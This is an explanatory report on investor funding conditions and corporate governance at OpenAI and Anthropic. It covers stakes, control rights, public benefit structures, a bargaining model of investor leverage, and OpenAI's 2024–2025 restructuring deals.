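# Investor funding conditions and the governance of frontier AI companies

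## How frontier AI companies are financed and governed

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training and running such systems takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which neither company could have paid for out of its early sales. In 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion of commitments in one fundraising round that valued it at $852 billion, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing shows that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June that year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

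Investors rarely provide such sums without terms. A funding condition is a term that makes money payable, repayable or reducible depending on what the company does or becomes. Some investors have required an AI company to change its legal form. Others have held back part of the money until the company lists its shares or reaches a milestone, or have paired an investment with the company's purchase of their cloud services. These terms matter to AI governance because OpenAI and Anthropic both chose legal structures meant to keep investors from controlling the largest decisions. Whether a condition defeats that purpose depends on what the investor bought and which powers came with it.

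### What an investor can buy

Common stock is the simplest form of ownership. Each share is a claim on a fraction of the company's value and carries a vote unless the company's charter says otherwise. If the company fails or is sold for a low price, common stockholders are paid last.

Preferred stock ranks ahead of common stock in the order of payment. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock because they can recover their money first if the company does badly and exchange their shares for common stock if it does well. They also tend to negotiate extra rights.

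A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when stated conditions are met. The lender and the company agree on a conversion price, or a formula for one, when they sign. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the early notes Amazon and Google bought from Anthropic convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic marketed its shares to the public at $70 to $78. At the higher conversion price, a $1 billion note becomes about 198 million shares, worth about $13.9 billion at the bottom of that range. Until it converts the note, the investor has most of the economic gain but is not a shareholder for that part of its investment.

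Convertible notes also distort a company's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. About $72 billion of the difference came from the rising value of notes and similar instruments, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company owed its noteholders shares at an old price, so the debt grew as the shares became more valuable, though no cash left the company.

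Large investors often promise a total and pay it in instalments, or tranches. The event that makes a tranche payable is its trigger, and the simplest trigger is a date. In February 2026, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, subject to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It paid in three equal parts, in April, July and October. The last payment could fall due earlier if OpenAI listed its shares, according to a footnote in SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Other triggers depend on what the company achieves, which exposes it for longer to the risk that some of the headline commitment may never arrive.

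Some investors also receive returns that don't come from shares, such as a revenue share or a technology licence. Under a revenue share, the company pays the investor a percentage of its sales, whether or not it makes a profit. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent, and the two companies agreed in April 2026 to cap the total at $38 billion, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. A technology licence lets the investor use the company's models and methods in its own products. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI runs to 2032 and has been non-exclusive since the April 2026 agreement.

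These commercial returns can rival what an investor hopes to make on its shares. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's (2026) report on Microsoft's annual filing, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That figure combines the revenue share with OpenAI's other payments to Microsoft, so it doesn't show how much came from the revenue share alone.

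### Powers that may or may not come with the money

A control right is a legal power to make or block a decision. Investors bargain over control rights separately from price. An investor can put in a very large sum and get almost no control rights.

The most familiar way for shareholders to influence a company is by voting. They ordinarily elect the directors and approve a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter. They do not vote on products, research or safety policy, which the board and the managers it appoints decide. A charter can also give some shareholders voting power out of proportion to the shares they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares other people buy.

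A board seat gives more power than a minority shareholder vote, since directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and can question management directly. But each director has only one of several votes and owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if a particular investor nominated them. A board observer can learn a great deal by attending meetings and reading the board papers, and can speak if the board allows it, but cannot vote.

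Consent rights let an investor veto actions named in the contract or charter, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above the investor's own. An investor can use these rights to stop a restructuring it dislikes, but not to force the company to do anything. Its bargaining power comes from what it can demand in return for its consent.

Information rights entitle an investor to accounts, budgets and sometimes notice of major events. These rights alone give the investor no control over decisions, but an investor without them may learn of a decision only after the company has made it, when it is too late to use a veto or threat.

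Even without control rights, an investor can have leverage, which is the ability to change a company's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. An investor can also hold a control right that gives it no leverage, such as a veto over an event that nobody is proposing.

Large technology companies have invested billions in frontier AI companies without taking control of them. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) suggests that regulation is the reason, writing that their stakes stop short of control only because control "would actually raise red flags". This is his opinion, and there are more ordinary explanations. A sought-after company can refuse to sell voting rights, and an investor that also sells it cloud computing earns money from the relationship with or without control.

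### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

In an ordinary American business corporation, directors answer to shareholders and must generally act in their financial interest. That duty may concern a founder who wants the freedom to delay a profitable product for safety reasons. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. A PBC can still sell shares, make profits and pay dividends. Anthropic is a PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

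PBC status protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission. It does much less to compel them to do so, because the law lets them decide how to balance profit against the mission, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that decision. PBC status also does not change who chooses the directors. If ordinary investors elect the board, they can replace directors whose decisions they dislike. A company that wants to keep investors from steering it therefore also needs a mechanism that gives someone else the power to appoint directors.

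A nonprofit parent controls OpenAI's business. A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its profits to private persons, so it cannot sell shares in itself, but it can control a business that does. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm to take investors' money, at first under a profit cap that limited each investor's total return. Since October 2025 that arm has been OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board. The Foundation has this power without owning most of the shares. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts its holding at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, and notes that of the two, only the Foundation appoints the board.

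Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the power to elect a majority of its directors belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders also hold a special share. The strength of the trust's authority is open to dispute, and thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule it. Either way, the arrangement keeps control from outside investors, but it is less clear how it divides control between the trustees and the people they are supposed to oversee.

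Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That ranking is hard to defend because OpenAI Group is also a PBC, so its directors have the same kind of balancing duty. The foundation can also appoint those directors, a power that PBC status does not provide.

### Who has invested, and how much they own

A reported stake needs a date, because each new issue of shares dilutes the existing ones. In OpenAI's 2026 round, for example, $122 billion of new money brought the company's valuation to $852 billion, so each earlier stake shrinks to 730/852, or about 86 percent, of its former size. SoftBank had about 11 percent in December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). That stake would fall to 9.4 percent, and SoftBank's new $30 billion investment would add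 3.5 percentage points. The total would be 12.9 percent, in line with the 13 percent reported in October 2026.

Microsoft's figure needs the same correction. In their joint statement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft put the stake at roughly 27 percent "on an as-converted diluted basis", counting every instrument that could become a share as if it already had. Writers were still repeating that number in the summer of 2026. The full 2026 round would reduce it to about 23 percent if Microsoft had bought nothing. Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026) reports that Microsoft took part but does not give the amount, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. New shares for employees would lower it. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November, reported in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, makes little difference because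 it shrinks each earlier holder's stake by less than 1 percent of its size.

The table's figures for Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI are their commitments, as listed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), divided by the $852 billion valuation. These figures are upper limits for that round and assume the commitments are paid in full. The Anthropic percentages come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

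**Main investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, as of November 2026**

| Company | Holder | Sum invested or committed | Approximate stake | Vote in choosing directors? | Source for sum or stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent, not an outside investor | 26% (October 2025) | Yes, appoints the board | Pritchard |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About $13.8bn from 2019 to October 2025 | 27% (October 2025); about 23% or somewhat more after the 2026 round (estimate) | No | HotHardware; OpenAI |
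| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6bn, paid | 13% (October 2026) | No | CNA |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50bn committed in 2026 | Up to 6% (estimate) | No | Nairametrics |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30bn committed in 2026 | Up to 3.5% (estimate) | No | Nairametrics |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $13bn invested, up to $20bn more committed | 14.7% (November 2026); 23.8% if all its notes converted | No, nonvoting shares | Infobae; Asianet Newsable |
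| Anthropic | Google | $12bn invested, up to $30bn more committed, $10bn of it paid at the listing | 13.7% (November 2026) | No, nonvoting shares | Infobae; Asianet Newsable |

The voting column covers only the election of directors. A holder marked "no" may still vote on a merger or a charter amendment where the charter or the law provides for it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet are the only large shareholders on Anthropic's list. The list omits several venture and sovereign funds with stakes worth billions because they are below the 5 percent disclosure threshold.

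### Say over structure and say over use

Investors can have say over structure, which is influence on the company's legal form, share classes, listing or profit rules. They can also have say over use, which is influence on whether and how the company trains, releases, restricts or deploys its most capable systems. An investor may have a lot of one and hardly any of the other.

The statement that OpenAI and Microsoft issued in October 2025 concerns both OpenAI's corporate structure and the use of its models. In it, Microsoft supports turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The companies also announced that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models" that meet certain capability criteria. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them. The word "now" implies that OpenAI's earlier terms with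 Microsoft had restricted such releases. If so, a commercial contract had given Microsoft, an investor, some say over the use of OpenAI's models without a vote on its board.

Investors have reasons to care more about a company's structure than about how it tests and deploys its models. Share classes and profit rules determine what their holding is worth, and lawyers can write precise conditions about them. A condition on how cautiously a company should test a model is harder to draft, and an investor that wanted one would need technical information it may have no right to see. Many terms that affect deployment have a commercial purpose. For example, a clause specifying which cloud a product must run on affects how the company sells a system, but gives the investor no power to delay or speed up the release of a dangerous one.

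Say over a company's structure can still affect say over use. Whoever appoints the directors indirectly chooses the people who approve a release, so a change of structure can alter decisions about use years later. Even without such a change, a company short of cash may bring a launch forward to satisfy the investor holding its next tranche of funding. Charters and prospectuses show little of that sort of pressure, so say over use is much harder to establish from public documents than say over structure.

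## How to judge whether a funding condition gives leverage

A funding condition gives an investor leverage if the company would lose something by not meeting it and the investor would be willing to let that happen. This depends partly on the contract's wording and partly on facts outside it, such as how much cash the company holds and how many other investors want its shares.

### Seven questions, in order

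Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if a condition has expired, nobody needs to estimate whether the company could have found the money elsewhere.

1. What does the condition require? A stock market listing or a change of legal form is a public event that anyone can verify. A technical milestone such as artificial general intelligence has no agreed test, which leaves room for a dispute just when the money falls due.

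2. Who decides whether the company has met it? An investor that can decide at its own discretion has something close to an option to invest, and can ask for other concessions before it pays. It has much less room if an auditor, a court or an expert panel decides. Some conditions depend on an outsider such as a regulator, so the company may fail them however willing it is.

3. What happens if the company fails? The investor may pay less, demand its money back or gain extra votes. It is also important whether the investor can waive the penalty, because it can then offer the waiver in exchange for something else.

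4. When does the condition expire? Once the company meets the trigger, the investor owes the money and would breach the contract by refusing to pay. From then on it can only threaten to stay out of the next round.

5. Could the company replace the money? It might find other investors, borrow, draw on its reserves or spend less. What counts is how much it could find before the bills fall due.

6. Would the investor hurt itself by withholding? Many investors in frontier AI companies already own shares whose price would fall if the company ran short of cash. Some also sell the company chips or cloud services and would lose a customer.

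7. Does the term reach structure or use? A deadline for a listing affects the company's structure. It affects use only if the company would have to train, release or restrict its systems differently in order to meet it.

### A simple bargaining model

Questions 5 and 6 call for numbers. The model below is an illustration and does not come from the research literature. It starts with the company's side:

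Most the company should concede = (sum withheld × share it cannot replace) + cost of delay

An investor's threat to withhold funding is credible only if withholding would cost it less than investing without the condition being met. If it withholds the money, it loses the amount by which its existing shares are marked down. If it invests anyway, it loses the difference between the price of the new shares and what they are worth to it without the change it wanted.

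Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of a company worth $200 billion and has promised another $8 billion if the company lets ordinary shareholders elect the board. The company could find 60 percent of the $8 billion elsewhere in time, but not the remaining $3.2 billion. The search would delay a data centre and cost another $0.8 billion. Refusing the condition would therefore cost the company $4 billion, so it should accept any condition that costs less than that. If its directors put the cost of giving up control of the board at $3 billion, they should accept.

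The investor thinks the new shares are worth only $6.5 billion to it without the votes, so it would lose $1.5 billion by paying anyway. If it withholds the money, other investors become worried and the company's valuation falls by 5 percent, which takes $1 billion off the value of the investor's existing shares. The investor loses less by withholding, so the company should believe the threat. If the valuation fell by more than 7.5 percent, the investor would lose more by withholding than by paying, and the threat would be a bluff. The investor should not count the value that votes would have added to its existing shares, because it won't get that value either way.

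Now suppose capital is plentiful. The company can replace 95 percent of the money within weeks, the delay costs it only $0.1 billion, and its valuation falls by 1 percent because new buyers pay nearly the same price.

**The invented example with scarce and plentiful capital**

| | Scarce capital | Plentiful capital |
|---|---|---|
| Sum withheld | $8bn | $8bn |
| Share the company cannot replace | 40% | 5% |
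| Cost of delay | $0.8bn | $0.1bn |
| Most the company should concede | $4.0bn | $0.5bn |
| Investor's loss if it withholds | $1.0bn | $0.2bn |
| Investor's loss if it pays anyway | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Should the company give up control of the board, at a cost of $3bn? | Yes | No |

When capital is plentiful, the company can replace an investor that withholds funding. This makes the threat to withhold more credible, because carrying it out would do little harm to the investor's existing holding, but much less useful, because the company has little reason to concede. When capital is very scarce, the company would concede a great deal, but the threat is less credible because a large investor might wipe out much of its own holding by carrying it out.

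The price of the new shares can also defeat an investor's threat to withhold funding. If the contract fixes that price and the company's value then rises, the shares become a bargain even if the company never meets the condition. OpenAI's valuation rose so much between March and November 2026 that an investor entitled to buy more shares at the March price would have given up a paper gain of more than 40 percent by withholding the money.

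The model counts each dollar the company doesn't receive as a dollar lost. This overstates the loss, because the company keeps the shares it would have sold. The model can also understate the loss if a missed payment leads to default on a chip contract, so any such damage should be included in the cost of delay. The model also leaves out reputation. An investor that funds many companies may accept a loss on one so that the others believe its next threat.

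### What research on venture capital contracts found

Venture capitalists, who invest in young private companies, have used staged payments and negotiated control rights for decades. Kaplan and Stromberg studied the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 companies in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). Fourteen venture firms supplied the contracts, which date from 1986 to 1999.

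The contracts allocated board seats, votes and claims on the company's value separately. The venture investors typically held claims on about half of a company's value, but they had a board majority in only 25 percent of financings. Founders had a board majority in 14 percent, and neither side did in the other 61 percent. Investors held a majority of the votes more often, in 53 percent of financings if the managers met all their targets and in 69 percent if they missed them. In one contract, the investors gained voting control if operating earnings fell below an agreed figure.

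In about 15 percent of the financings, the investors held back part of the money and made it depend on what the company later did or achieved. Across the whole sample, they committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million at closing. Two companies received only 5 percent of the promised sum up front. Investors tied the remaining money to a specific action by the company more often than to its financial results, so conditions that require a company to act are not unique to AI.

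Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors with board and voting majorities were more likely to make payments depend on milestones, so staged money did not substitute for control in these contracts. Withholding money limits an investor's losses, but someone still has to change the company's course. Strömberg explained in Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power* that the parties need "to allocate control so that things can be changed if goals are not met." OpenAI's main outside investors have no vote in choosing its directors, so one that withholds a payment lacks the power that often accompanied staged money in the venture sample.

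The investors usually lost their special powers when the company went public. In 95 percent of the financings, their preferred shares converted automatically into common stock if the company listed on good enough terms. The median price threshold was three times what they had paid. If a frontier AI investor's contract follows this pattern, a condition that pushes the company to list also ends the investor's consent rights sooner.

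Some evidence suggests that investors use the powers they negotiate. Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, examined 67 investments by 11 venture firms and found that investors intervened more in management where they had more control. This doesn't establish that control led to the intervention, since investors may insist on more control where they already expect trouble.

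Staging also gives investors regular occasions to check on a company before they pay more. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested this in a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored more often in industries with few tangible assets, high market values relative to book value and heavy research spending. The last two features describe frontier AI companies well, so one would expect their investors to pay in many small instalments. But SoftBank paid its $30 billion of 2026 in just three instalments, which were due on set dates, and an investor learns nothing about a company's progress when a date passes.

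Deals of this size may also differ from venture deals in how easily a company can replace an investor's money. OpenAI's March 2026 round was about 27,000 times as large as the median round in the 2003 study. Very few firms could replace $30 billion, compared with the hundreds that could replace a few million dollars. But a famous company can attract sovereign funds, chip makers and the public, which a small start-up can't count on.

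The investors' motives differ too. Kaplan and Stromberg chose to study venture capitalists because such investors care about a company's value and gain little else from controlling it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also do business with the companies they fund, and may accept a poor return on their shares to protect those sales. Kaplan and Stromberg's sample covers only 59 percent of the rounds that the 119 companies had completed, and the two economists already had a relationship with the venture firms in it.

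### How replaceable capital has been

OpenAI could replace an investor's money far more easily in March 2026 than in the previous autumn. It sought $110 billion and secured commitments of $122 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. With demand above its target, an investor that threatened to withhold a few billion dollars would have had little leverage.

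By September, OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors wanted to buy. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and, Nairametrics reported, cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Investors had wired about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, and one person familiar with the deal expected the rest within weeks. On 12 November, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The higher figure may include pledges or money that arrived after the first close.

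The round was still open on 1 December. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had given investors more time to join. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) says the company was still seeking $20 billion.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the model. Suppose an investor had withheld $30 billion from OpenAI that autumn. The company found between $11 billion and $15 billion in about two months, which would have left 50 to 63 percent of the withheld sum unreplaced.

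That estimate is probably too high, because it measures demand at one price, and OpenAI might have filled the round by cutting the price again. $30 billion buys about 2.1 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and 2.4 percent at $1.25 trillion. The lower price costs the existing owners about a quarter of a percentage point, worth roughly $3 billion, which is far less than the $30 billion. A company that can fill a round by cutting its price has no reason to concede more to a threatening investor than the cheaper shares would cost it.

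Investors were also still funding AI companies. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its November listing, according to Exame, though at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when many had expected $2 trillion. The listing may have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, or investors may have preferred Anthropic.

Delay would have been expensive for OpenAI. Exame puts its latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites an earlier report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. OpenAI had also postponed its listing until 2027, and its lack of a credit rating from the main agencies could make borrowing more expensive. Rising sales gave it some relief, with third-quarter revenue reaching $10 billion, nearly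 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

Anthropic was in a much stronger position. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the prospectus passages that thezvi quotes. Together these reserves came to $131.7 billion, or 93 percent of all the capital it had raised. If an investor had withheld $10 billion, Anthropic would have gone without a sum equal to 8 percent of its reserves. The same amount would have covered OpenAI's operating losses for about two months.

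Anthropic's reserves look smaller when compared with its future bills. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi reproduces, it owes about $450 billion over seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, few of which it can cancel. If its revenue fell, it could need outside money again. Its cash balance in June 2026 also doesn't show how much leverage investors had years earlier, when Anthropic had little revenue and agreed to the terms of its first convertible notes.

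### Common errors

A headline sum may include money that has not been paid, though many accounts treat it all as paid. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported that $35 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion depended on the company going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. Adding the whole sum to OpenAI's cash makes the company look more independent than it was and obscures where investors could have leverage. An investor cannot withhold money it has already paid, so it would need a right to repayment to threaten the company over that money.

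Analysts can also mistake a redacted trigger for a known one. Companies sometimes black out the key terms of contracts they file with securities regulators, and journalists then rely on people who describe them from memory or from one side's point of view. A phrase such as "if the company goes public" leaves out the deadline, the minimum size of the listing and any right to waive the condition. Without those details, questions 2 to 4 have no firm answer, so an estimate of leverage should cover the plausible range.

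The hardest error to avoid is assuming that a funding condition caused what followed it. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record* reported that the round could shrink by up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, and OpenAI restructured in October 2025. That sequence is equally consistent with OpenAI giving way to pressure and with it accepting the condition because it already planned to restructure. Better evidence of influence would be a plan that changed after the investor set its terms, or board papers in which the directors weighed the disadvantages of complying against the loss of the money.

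## Judging a condition that the company must restructure

OpenAI raised money in October 2024 and March 2025 on terms that depended on a change in its legal structure. At the time, its investors held capped claims on the profits of a limited liability company (LLC) that a nonprofit controlled, and OpenAI had warned them that its mission took precedence over profit. The nonprofit's board also decided who ran the business. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him after almost all employees backed him. Investors therefore had reasons to want both a larger share of the profits and a weaker nonprofit board. A restructuring condition could give them the larger share without weakening the board.

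### The October 2024 round

The venture firm Thrive Capital led the October 2024 round, in which OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank also took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). OpenAI had two years, until October 2026, to move to a for-profit structure. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, says the company told investors it would make this change, which leaves open who first proposed it.

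Accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI missed the deadline. Axios reported that investors could ask for their money back. The Peak, relaying documents that the New York Times had seen, reported that the money would convert to debt. OpenAI would owe $6.6 billion either way, but a right to ask for repayment would let each investor choose between the cash and its stake, whichever was worth more. Automatic conversion to debt would remove that choice, and an investor whose stake had risen in value would need OpenAI's agreement to get it back.

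Both accounts may describe the same contract. If the investors had bought convertible notes, a missed deadline could have left them as lenders with a right to repayment. The two sides could also have agreed on a lower valuation, with OpenAI keeping the cash and giving the investors more shares for it. That would have suited a company short of money and investors who still believed in it, so the repayment right may have mattered mostly as a way for the investors to get a lower price.

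OpenAI's growth soon made repayment unattractive. In March 2025 new investors valued the company at $260 billion before counting their own money. At that price, the $6.6 billion stake was worth about $10.9 billion, so investors who demanded their money back would have given up a paper gain of $4.3 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the March price partly reflected an expectation that OpenAI would restructure. Still, the repayment right was most useful to investors if OpenAI did badly, when the company would have had the most trouble finding the cash.

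OpenAI in turn asked its backers in this round not to invest in rival start-ups, as The Peak noted. Intelligize's *5 Questions Raised by OpenAI’s For-Profit Shift*, citing Reuters, puts the number of rivals at five and says that one was reportedly xAI, the AI company of OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. A request is weaker than a contractual ban. Musk alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI and Microsoft had imposed a ban and so broken antitrust law, but in March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found the evidence lacking, according to Fortune (2025). The request still suggests that OpenAI had bargaining power, since a company that badly needs each investor's money can rarely risk asking investors to turn down other deals.

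OpenAI later described its position as much weaker. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors in its recent rounds had declined to invest because of its structure. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, which made the letter public, finds this hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in the October round.

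Both claims can be true, since some investors may have stayed away while the rest together offered more than $6.6 billion. If so, no single investor in the round had much leverage, because OpenAI could have replaced it. The investors who stayed away had more leverage, even without a contract, because OpenAI would soon need several times as much money and could not raise it all from the same investors.

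### SoftBank's $40 billion commitment

OpenAI's next deal was about six times as large. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, and planned to have co-investors provide $10 billion of that. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion was due unconditionally in April, and up to $30 billion would follow in December if OpenAI's for-profit arm completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". OpenAI had until the end of 2025 to do this or, "in certain circumstances", until early 2026. If it failed, the December payment would fall to $10 billion.

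An economic waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI's rules capped the returns of investors and employees and sent the rest to the nonprofit. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned how OpenAI divided its profits. It did not mention who appointed the directors, and OpenAI could satisfy it while the nonprofit kept control of the board. SoftBank published only a summary, not the contract, so the full definition may have been longer.

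Reports differ on how much money depended on the condition. By SoftBank's figures, OpenAI would receive $40 billion if it met the condition and $20 billion if it didn't, with the $20 billion split equally between April and December. But Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, and a CNBC article carried by NBC DFW both reported that SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion.

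The second reading compares figures calculated differently. The $30 billion excludes co-investors' money, but the $20 billion in SoftBank's notice is the total of the two payments before SoftBank passes on any part of them. In April, SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of the first $10 billion and co-investors paid the other $2.5 billion. Under the notice, co-investors could not reduce the $10 billion SoftBank would owe in December if OpenAI missed the deadline. SoftBank's own contribution would therefore have been $17.5 billion.

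**What OpenAI stood to lose by missing SoftBank's deadline**

| Sum measured | Condition met | Condition missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's whole commitment, including co-investors' share | $40bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| SoftBank's own money, as Ghaffary reports it | $30bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| SoftBank's own money, after the April split | $30bn | $17.5bn | $12.5bn |

For OpenAI, the right figure is $20 billion, the amount it would have lost the right to receive. Its actual loss might have been smaller, since Ghaffary reported that it could look for other investors to make up the difference. If the co-investors had still paid the $7.5 billion they were due to contribute in December, on top of SoftBank's $10 billion, the round would have totaled $27.5 billion, leaving a shortfall of $12.5 billion. To reduce the shortfall to $10 billion, co-investors would have had to contribute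 $10 billion in December.

Withholding the money would also have hurt SoftBank financially. The contract fixed the valuation at $260 billion, but in February 2026, two months after its last payment, SoftBank agreed to invest again at a valuation of $730 billion. That made its 11 percent stake, for which it had paid $34.6 billion, worth about $80 billion. If SoftBank had invested $12.5 billion less, it would have missed a paper gain of roughly $16 billion.

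SoftBank could not have known the 2026 price when it signed, and buyers paid that price for shares in a restructured company. A capped claim on the old LLC would have been worth less. SoftBank also had some reason to want a smaller bill, since it planned to finance most of its April payment with bank loans. But its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said in June 2025 that he was "all in" on OpenAI (Newsio, 2025), so it is hard to believe that he wanted to get out of the deal. The threat was probably credible in March 2025 and weaker by the end of the year.

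### From the first plan to the final structure

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, was to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC that the nonprofit no longer controlled. In a blog post that Fortune (2024) quoted, OpenAI explained that investors putting in so much capital "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". When SoftBank signed its agreement the following March, OpenAI still intended to make the business independent of the nonprofit, according to Ghaffary's source.

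Opponents had several ways to resist the restructuring. Musk had sued and made an unsuccessful bid to buy the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) recounts. Former employees and nonprofit leaders appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated. State attorneys general supervise charities, and these two could block the plan. An open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (April 2025), urged them to block it. Its signatories, including legal experts and former OpenAI staff, objected that the plan would move control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a charity to a business.

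On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended nonprofit control. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, and ordinary stock would still replace the capped claims. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the two plans and found that nonprofit control was the one key difference. OpenAI (2025) attributed its decision to hearing from civic leaders and to discussions with the two attorneys general.

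SoftBank publicly approved about a week later. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed" and that OpenAI still had to finish by the end of the year, according to NBC DFW. Microsoft had not yet agreed, and its consent had to be negotiated separately. OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025, about two months before the deadline.

SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. Co-investors put in $11 billion over the two closings, more than the $10 billion set aside for them. OpenAI therefore received $41 billion in total, slightly more than the original commitment, and the nonprofit kept control of the board.

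### What investors obtained

The recapitalization changed what investors owned and what OpenAI's directors owed them. It did not change who chose the directors.

**OpenAI's structure before and after October 2025**

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' claim | Capped share of profits | Stock without a profit cap |
| Duty of those running the business | Mission takes precedence over profit | Directors balance the mission, shareholders and others affected |
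| Stock market listing | No conventional shares to list | Possible |
| Power to appoint directors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |

The condition was closely connected to the financial terms of SoftBank's securities. In April 2025, SoftBank bought "convertible interest rights". Once OpenAI met the condition, these could become preferred shares with priority up to the sum SoftBank had invested. If OpenAI listed, they would automatically turn into common stock, and SoftBank would lose that priority but get shares it could sell to the public.

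The restructuring gave OpenAI the option to list, but SoftBank's published terms did not require it to do so by any date. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, though it said some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). It later postponed the listing until 2027.

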